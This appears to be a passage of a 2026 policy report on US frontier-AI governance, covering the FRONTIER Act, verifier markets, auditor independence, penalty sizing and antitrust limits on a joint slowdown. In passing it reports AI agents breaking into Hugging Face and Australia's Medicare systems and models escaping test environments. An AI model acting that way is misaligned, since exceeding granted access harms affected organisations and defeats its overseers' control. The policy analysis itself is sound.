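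The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would use California's threshold of 10^26 operations and create two tiers of duties. According to BillTrack50, "large" developers would publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they followed it. "Very large" developers would also be continuously assessed by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The revenue thresholds for the two tiers are $50 million and $5 billion, according to the tracking service PolicyRisk.

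The annual auditor checks whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company with a modest framework can pass easily, as under SB 53. The IVO would instead judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). This is much closer to judging safety, though someone still has to define "acceptable".

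Developers would report critical incidents to an under secretary of commerce, and large ones would also report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and to enforce the law alongside the Justice Department. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Unlike most of the other proposals, this power could be used before a model's launch. It would apply only to an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a break-in that did modest damage would be very unlikely to qualify.

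Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI has endorsed the idea of compulsory outside reviews.

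The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It went to two House committees in July and does not seem to have moved since. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a mandate on AI whose practical form is still unclear. Trahan will be in the majority, but the bill will compete with stricter ones. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before a model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Trump could veto any of these bills.

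### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed private verifiers owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that a government set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their work and revoke the licenses of those that failed.

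The main attraction is that a government with little expertise would have to judge only a few regulators instead of every model. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the start of a "competitive marketplace" of this kind.

Enforcement depends on whether the government can measure the results. It could set a target for how often models escape from test environments, such as once in a million runs, because people can count the escapes they notice. A target for the risk that a model helps someone start a pandemic would be harder to enforce. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so a lax verifier might look as good as a strict one for years.

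Developers would have a reason to choose a lax monitor. Credit-rating agencies are a worrying precedent because they also had official standing. The SEC had recognized certain agencies since 1975, and many investors had to rely on their ratings, but agencies still inflated ratings before the 2008 crisis.

The market for AI verifiers is also very small, and several laboratories use the same few, including METR and Apollo. PolicyRisk notes that the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office monitor whether there are enough verifiers. If there were only three, the government might be unwilling to revoke a verifier's license.

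### Who checks the auditor

The White House Accord has each company hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 but does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. For example, an auditor might review controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the major risks. Customers could easily mistake the resulting report for a general endorsement.

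Avani Desai recommends minimum qualifications for AI assessors. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from this requirement, but her argument is sound. She also wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start and to submit to independent quality reviews. She points out that technical evaluators understand models, while professional auditors understand evidence and internal controls, and neither skill is enough to assess everything. METR researchers and a team from an accounting firm, for example, would probably notice different failures.

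Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Transluce will describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard on minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. This will help readers compare assessments, but an evaluator that ignored the standard would face no penalty.

Financial auditors once relied on a similar system. The large American accounting firms reviewed one another's work every three years in a program run by their professional association, and no large firm ever failed a review. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, passed a review by Deloitte shortly after Enron's collapse. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services.

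Congress replaced this arrangement in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose members the Supreme Court later made easier to dismiss. Only two of the five members may be accountants, and the SEC must approve the board's rules and budget. Most of the board's money comes from fees on listed companies rather than from the auditors it inspects. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The 2002 law also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

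PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023 and about 39 percent in 2024. These figures overstate the general problem because inspectors look for risky audits. Better evidence on the effect of inspections comes from foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, some of which worked in countries that refused to let the inspectors in. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, so the prospect of inspection seems to have made them stricter.

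Official inspections can be compromised too. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because former PCAOB staff had told the firm which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In AI evaluation, a similarly small pool of people moves between the overseers and the companies they oversee. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

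Who chooses and pays auditors may matter even more than inspections. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

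Anthropic's June framework offered both safeguards, random assignment and a common fund, as options, but neither appears in CNA's account of its later draft bill. The Gujarat auditors had a far simpler job because anyone with the right instrument could repeat a measurement. A second team evaluating a frontier model would find it harder to show that the first had been lenient, so the choice of evaluator probably matters more.

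### What a penalty has to cost

Suppose a developer earns $70 billion a year, or about $5.75 billion every 30 days. Suppose also that waiting 30 days for a safety test would cost it only 2 percent of that, or $115 million, because customers keep paying for its existing models. If the company cares only about money, a penalty deters it from skipping the test when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds $115 million.

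The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of yearly revenue, would be $2.1 billion. That would deter the company if the regulator caught more than about 5.5 percent of breaches (the $115 million gain divided by the $2.1 billion fine). A penalty of $1.5 million a day, close to the maximum for American grid companies, comes to $45 million over 30 days. That would not deter the company even if the regulator caught every breach, because the company would still be $70 million ahead after paying.

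If the delay cost ten times more, $1.15 billion, perhaps because a rival was about to release a better model, the regulator would have to catch almost 55 percent of breaches for the larger fine to deter them. The following table assumes that the regulator always imposes the maximum fine.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Share of breaches to catch if the delay costs $115 million | If it costs $1.15 billion |
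|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million once (SB 53) | $1 million | Never enough | Never enough |
| $1 million a day (FRONTIER Act) | $30 million | Never enough | Never enough |
| $1.5 million a day | $45 million | Never enough | Never enough |
| 3 percent of yearly revenue | $2.1 billion | 5.5 percent | 55 percent |
| A 90-day block on the model | $345 million or $3.45 billion | 33 percent | 33 percent |

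Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. At a tenth of it, $210 million, the regulator would have to catch 55 percent of breaches even in the cheaper case. But a skipped 30-day test is easy to catch, because anyone can compare the dates. Breaches of the sealed-environment rule are much harder to find, though that rule is cheaper to obey. If sealing the environment costs $5 million in engineers' time, the $45 million penalty deters breaches once the regulator catches more than 11 percent of them. Fixed daily penalties can therefore work for cheap precautions, but they fail for expensive ones.

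The way a law counts violations can greatly change these sums. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that its poorly secured tests were a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that he is seeking $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but if a court counted each misled customer as a violation, the penalty for 46,000 customers would be $115 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

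Bonta also wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he complains of, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Giving up the profits is an imperfect deterrent because it only returns a company to where it started, so one that might escape notice would still come out ahead on average. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

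### Blocking, expulsion and publicity

Unlike a fine, a block can deter breaches without the regulator knowing what the model is worth. In the example, a 90-day block costs the company three times as much as the 30 days it saved, so the block deters if the regulator catches more than a third of breaches, whether the delay costs $115 million or ten times that. A block also stops the danger, whereas a company can pay a fine and continue.

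A mistaken block can do a great deal of harm, as the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's two models showed, and it hurts customers who depend on the model as well as the company. A regulator may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty, which lowers the chance that a breach has any consequences.

Suspending a company's permit can affect it more than a fine, as the case of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary, shows. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company did not give regulators a full account. Within weeks California suspended Cruise's permits, which took its cars off the state's roads. The federal traffic safety agency later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

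Expulsion from a voluntary body such as SAFA would work like a block only if insurers or government buyers required membership. Expulsion might then cost a member more than any fine in the table. The threat is weakest against the largest members, because a frontier AI standards body that expelled OpenAI would lose much of its funding, data and purpose.

Publicity is the one penalty that evaluators can already impose, because it needs no legal power. In the example, it would deter the company if bad press cost it more than $115 million, or 0.16 percent of a year's revenue. The company would lose that much if about one customer in 600 left for a year. That is a small share, but most customers cannot judge an evaluator's report, and after the summer of 2026 they would have had trouble finding a leading laboratory with a clean record to move to. The evaluator also has to be free to publish. Transluce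 can tell the public that OpenAI refused a request, but it cannot publish what it found about an internal model.

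## Legitimacy, representation and competition law

A safety body that could find breaches and punish them would still have to explain to a developer, or a voter, what gave it the right to make the rules. Supporters of a joint body can offer an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of the knowledge needed to write good safety standards is inside the companies.
2. Legislatures are too slow to write the standards themselves.
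3. Whoever makes rules must answer to the people they affect.
4. A joint body, in which companies help write the standards and a public agency can overrule them, meets all three conditions.

Critics have attacked every step. Competition law is a separate difficulty, because the members of such a body would be competitors agreeing on how to run their businesses.

### What the companies know

The companies' engineers know things that outsiders mostly learn from the companies' own reports, such as which network path let an agent out of a test. The US government has also been bad at keeping people with this experience. The Commerce Department fired CAISI director Collin Burns within days. Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares for the job. White House officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to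 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Officials can assess models themselves, though. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Part of the companies' advantage comes from keeping their records private, which a law could change. Two academics exposed the Nasdaq dealers using only public price quotes.

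Companies' technical knowledge also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may be able to estimate that a test environment will leak once in 10,000 runs. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on who would be harmed and what they get in return, and engineers have no special authority on that question. It would make sense for company experts to draft the technical requirements and for a public body to set the limit on risk. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice instead let developers choose the level of risk they will accept.

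Letting the companies draft the rules also invites capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Even without bribery, a body that gets its information, staff and money from three laboratories will often be told that a precaution is impossible when it is only expensive, and will have few ways to check. The usual proposed remedy is a board with an independent majority, which Hassabis favors. Such a board could vote down a rule that plainly suited the industry, but it would be less effective against slanted information, because part-time directors depend on papers written by staff, most of whom would come from the laboratories. The independent members would need some staff of their own, and someone other than the companies would have to choose them. The body could also publish its reasons whenever it rejected a stricter draft, so that outside experts could check any claim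 that a precaution was impossible.

### Whether legislatures are too slow

Congress has been slow to regulate AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft in June, and the FRONTIER Act that followed has not become law.

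Legislatures can be slow, but California passed SB 53 in 2025 and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The EU's rules for high-risk systems fell behind partly because the private committees writing the standards were late. A joint industry-government body with a public override would need a statute, so it would still depend on the legislature. A statute could also let an ordinary agency update the rules without going back to Congress. Slowness is a good reason for a legislature to delegate, but it does not show that companies should share the delegated power.

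Some critics fear that a weak industry body would make the legislature even slower, because legislators who would rather not act could point to it as evidence that someone already has. Senator Sanders, who asked in September for binding international rules, also planned a bill to ban AI that might escape human control. Bill Gates said the same month that self-regulation was not enough, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticized it, as Stan reported.

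Some evidence suggests that industry standard-setting can delay government action. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, so the industry's plan has already given officials a reason to wait. In electricity, Congress left the voluntary system in place until after the 2003 blackout, though nobody can know whether it would have acted sooner without that system.

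At least one of SAFA's founders is also asking for a law. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company supported the Obernolte–Trahan framework and a Senate proposal led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, adding "Whatever we can get through". That makes it harder to claim that the companies designed SAFA to prevent legislation, but the critics' objection still stands because a weak body can displace a law whatever its founders intended.

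An expiry date is a better answer. The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for only three years. Congress could likewise recognize a joint body for a fixed term, with its powers ending unless Congress renewed them. If the standards disappeared at the end of the term, companies that disliked them could wait and lobby for delay. Companies would have a reason to make the body work if a public agency took over the standards or stricter state laws came back into force.

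Expiry dates can also cause unintended lapses. A 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress missed the renewal date during a government shutdown.

### Who should have a say

Political theorists disagree about who is entitled to a say in a decision. Some say it is the people who must obey the rule, which would give developers the best claim to seats on a safety body, and Meta and Cohere as good a claim as OpenAI. Others say it is everyone the rule affects, which would make the public's claim at least as strong as the developers'. The public includes people who never agreed to the risk, such as a patient whose hospital loses its records to a runaway AI agent.

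Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, voiced the smaller developers' complaint on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the large laboratories' plan a "cartel", because a few dominant firms would write the rules and set the pace for everyone else. His main precedent is the credit-rating industry. The SEC recognized three agencies in 1975 without publishing criteria for joining them, and 25 years later there were still only three. This is slightly unfair to the SEC, which did recognize a few others before mergers brought the number back to three, but the case still shows how official approval can protect the firms that already have it. Gomez also cites the exemption from competition law that European carmakers won in 1985, which they justified on the grounds that cars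 were complex, safety-critical machines.

Cohere would benefit from weaker rivals, so its view is not neutral either. But Gomez does not object to common standards as such. He told a conference in Toronto that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). In November Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, other companies and six governments. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce this, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

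A standard can exclude a small developer without naming it. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is about 0.007 percent of revenue for a company that earns $70 billion, but 2 percent for one that earns $250 million. The standards body can reduce this problem by exempting small companies or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

Open models are harder to accommodate. OpenAI could easily follow a rule that every developer must be able to switch off its model, because it runs its models on computers it controls. A developer that publishes its model for download could not, because other people would already have copies. Giving open-model developers a seat would at least ensure that someone pointed this out before the rule passed. They should not have a veto, since a model that can help make a pathogen may be more dangerous when nobody can withdraw it. A rule that excludes open models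 might be justified in that case, but the body should have to state the exclusion openly and allow an appeal to someone who doesn't compete with the excluded company.

Companies that use AI have their own complaint, which America's AI Deployer Council raised in November 2026. A bank or hospital that builds a service on a frontier model may be bound by contract to follow a safety standard, and would lose the service if the body blocked the model, much as Anthropic's customers did in June. Deployers also see failures that laboratories miss, because they use the models in ordinary work. But they are not a substitute for the public, since a bank may care more about uninterrupted service than about a rare catastrophe.

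The public can usually take part through a comment period. Anyone may write to the SEC about a FINRA rule, for example. But few citizens have time to read a draft on test environments. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee found in 2006 that federal agencies tended to change their rules much more in response to comments from businesses than to comments from others. Funding can help correct this imbalance. California's utility regulator requires utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its cases, and an AI body could fund expert groups in the same way.

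Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead put public representatives on AI companies' boards. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, in which AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Each board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. This would give the public far more leverage than a comment period. It would also require Congress to approve individual companies, though supporters of a joint body assume Congress is too slow. The framework is not yet a bill and does not define an "AI company".

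People in other countries have no vote for Congress and would probably have no seat on an American board. Yet the laboratories sell much the same models everywhere, so the board's standards would in effect apply abroad. After the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare, an American board would have had to judge harm done to Australians. China Daily, a state newspaper, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan, calling it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China has an interest in presenting safety rules as a way to hold it back, though Amodei's essay did mention slowing China's progress.

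The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that giving a say to everyone a decision might affect would mean including almost everyone on Earth, which no standards board can do. It would be more practical for other countries to use their own powers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members could make access to their combined markets depend on testing before release and independent audits. The AI Act already gives the EU such a power. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes LaForge and Orr's argument, which looks ahead to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. An American body could make this easier by publishing its tests and accepting results from foreign institutes, so that developers would not have to repeat the same work for each country.

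### What a public override adds

A joint body would be accountable to the public mainly through the agency that can overrule it, because voters can replace the president and members of Congress, who control the agency, but not a private board. An agency that approved every standard without reading it might satisfy the Constitution under *Consumers' Research*, but the public would have no real say. An agency as small as CAISI would seldom be able to explain why it agreed with a standard, let alone write a better one.

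Reviewing rules properly and consulting everyone with a claim to a say also take time, which weakens the argument that such a body can act quickly. One compromise is to let urgent rules take effect at once but lapse after, say, six months unless the body has taken public comments and the agency has approved the rule on its merits. The body could then respond within days to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, and the companies could not easily use the fast route to pass a permanent weak rule.

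Developers should be able to appeal a mistaken block, and consumer groups and smaller rivals should be able to appeal a standard they consider too weak or that they think shuts out competitors for no good reason. With these additions, the case for a joint body is fairly good, provided that Congress creates it and funds it properly. The same case gives little support to a body that the companies run alone.

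### When US law lets rivals agree on a standard

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), whatever their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

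Courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason because standards often help buyers. If every manufacturer uses the same plug, a customer can choose any lamp, and the manufacturers still compete on price and quality. Congress also gave standards bodies some protection in a 2004 amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A body that notifies the government generally faces ordinary damages instead of the triple damages that private plaintiffs can normally win. To qualify, it needs open participation, a balance of interests and an appeals process, which are roughly what Gomez says the large laboratories would not provide. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, so a SAFA with an open process might be better protected than its members.

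The companies have little official advice on where the limits are. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's commentary *The "Safety" Cartel*.

### How members have misused standards bodies

Two Supreme Court cases show what the companies would have to guard against. The first concerned the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose boiler code had the force of law in 46 states. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president, who was also vice-chairman of the society's boiler subcommittee, worked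 with its chairman on a letter asking whether a delay met the code. The chairman then wrote the society's reply. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to persuade customers that the Hydrolevel device was unsafe, and Hydrolevel went out of business.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held the society liable because it had given its volunteers authority to speak in its name, even though it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme. SAFA would face the same risk if, for example, a Google engineer on one of its committees answered a question about a rival's safeguards and Google's sales staff passed the answer around. The simplest precaution is to bar people from interpreting a rule when their employer competes with the company concerned.

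*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes, as well as steel ones, to protect wiring in buildings. Many states and cities adopted the code as law. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the vote, and paid their costs. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they had in effect been lobbying the government, which the antitrust laws allow. The Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result.

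Together the cases suggest that a voluntary AI standard could expose the members of the body that wrote it to antitrust suits, even if a state later adopted the standard as law. They do not forbid companies to vote on standards. In *Allied Tube* the Court noted that private standards can benefit competition when the procedure prevents members with an economic interest in the outcome from biasing it, so independent majorities and balanced voting also have legal value.

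### When government supervision protects an agreement

Agreements that a state orders and supervises may be immune from federal antitrust law. *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) limited this immunity. Practicing dentists held six of the board's eight seats. After dentists complained about cheaper competitors who whitened teeth, the board sent at least 47 letters telling these competitors to stop, and most of the competitors left the business. The board was a state agency, but the Court held that a board controlled by active members of the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Someone outside the market must actually review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them.

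The active supervision requirement is stricter than the one in *Consumers' Research*. If California let a board dominated by AI companies decide which auditors were acceptable, and officials approved its decisions without reading them, the companies could still be liable under federal antitrust law. An independent majority on the board would be a good protection, because the requirement applies to boards that market participants control.

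For federal regulation, the closest case is *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Investors accused ten large banks of agreeing to sell newly issued shares only to buyers who promised to buy more later at higher prices or pay inflated commissions. The Court dismissed the antitrust claims because they were incompatible with securities law. The SEC had and used the power to supervise the conduct, the conduct was central to the securities markets, and antitrust courts might punish practices that the SEC would permit.

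SAFA could not use this defense now. No federal agency has a comparable power over agreements between AI developers, and CAISI still has no basis in statute. An executive order would not be enough, because it cannot repeal the Sherman Act. If Congress created an AI regulator that approved joint standards and supervised them closely, the companies might be protected even if the law did not mention antitrust. Congress would still be wise to mention it, because *Credit Suisse* relied heavily on the SEC's long experience, which a new regulator would lack.

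### A shared test and a shared slowdown

Suppose SAFA's members agree to run the same test for biological-weapons knowledge on every new model and publish the scores, while each company decides for itself whether to release its models. Customers could compare products more easily, and the companies would keep competing. A court would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold the agreement, unless the members had chosen the test to make a rival look bad or used their meetings to exchange release dates and prices.

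If AI companies agreed not to train any model above a certain size for six months, customers would get a better model later than they would under competition. This looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts may treat as illegal in itself. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested something similar, writing that coordination could extend to limits on training computation and on the use of AI to improve AI.

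Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have trouble using safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the defense, ruling that competitors may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument for a slowdown, that the race between laboratories makes each of them careless, is quite close to the one the Court rejected. A shared test is easier to defend because it gives buyers better information, a benefit antitrust law recognizes, whereas a slowdown largely benefits people who may never buy a model.

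Under an intermediate arrangement, members promise not to release a model until it has passed a shared test. Courts have often accepted safety certification, and a ban that applied only to models shown to be dangerous might survive a competition law challenge. A rule that delayed every release by 30 days would be harder to defend. The contract fines that would make an industry body's rule binding would also make the rule look more like an agreement to restrict output.

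Competitors can also harm the public by slowing innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled that year without admitting it. A court that allowed rivals to coordinate the pace of research for good reasons would need a way to tell those reasons from bad ones.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the slowdown. They filed the suit in federal court in California on behalf of other paying users. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the agreement would make subscriptions less valuable, and that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs do not object to the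 companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their position matches the distinction in *Allied Tube* between lobbying a government and making a private rule.

The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Their evidence includes the other executives' public support for Amodei on the same day, but endorsing an essay is not a promise to train smaller models. They must also show harm. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which another federal judge in California dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers may face the same difficulty. The court does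 not seem to have ruled on their claims by early December.

### The argument over a waiver

Amodei expected this problem, and in his essay he asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Altman wrote that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin, and his colleague Lehane said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver. Amodei and OpenAI may have meant different kinds of cooperation, since exchanging reports of dangerous behavior needs much less legal protection than a joint limit on training.

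Andrew Ferguson of the FTC was hostile to the idea. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that the companies wanted to keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover AI, and that any laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. No company had asked for a meeting by then, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

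By 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This is a much larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver. On the same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and smaller companies also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

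Two former officials who had been tough on the technology industry thought the companies needed no exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who had run the antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a special exemption. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many still thought official guidance would help.

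The quickest form of guidance is a business review letter. Companies describe a planned arrangement in detail, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. SAFA could ask for one before adopting a shared test. The letter would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing, though a court might find it persuasive. A letter about a slowdown would give companies little reassurance, even if the department were willing to write one.

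Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their data. NDTV Profit reported in September that the annual defense bill included the proposal. The exemption would protect companies that exchange warnings, which is probably legal already, but a joint slowdown would remain as legally risky as before.

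The Defense Production Act might go further. It allows federal officials to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. A president who believed that uncontrolled AI threatened the country could try to use the Act for a supervised slowdown, although opponents would surely argue that Congress meant it to increase production. Trump, who called the fear of AI taking over the world "a hoax", was unlikely to try.
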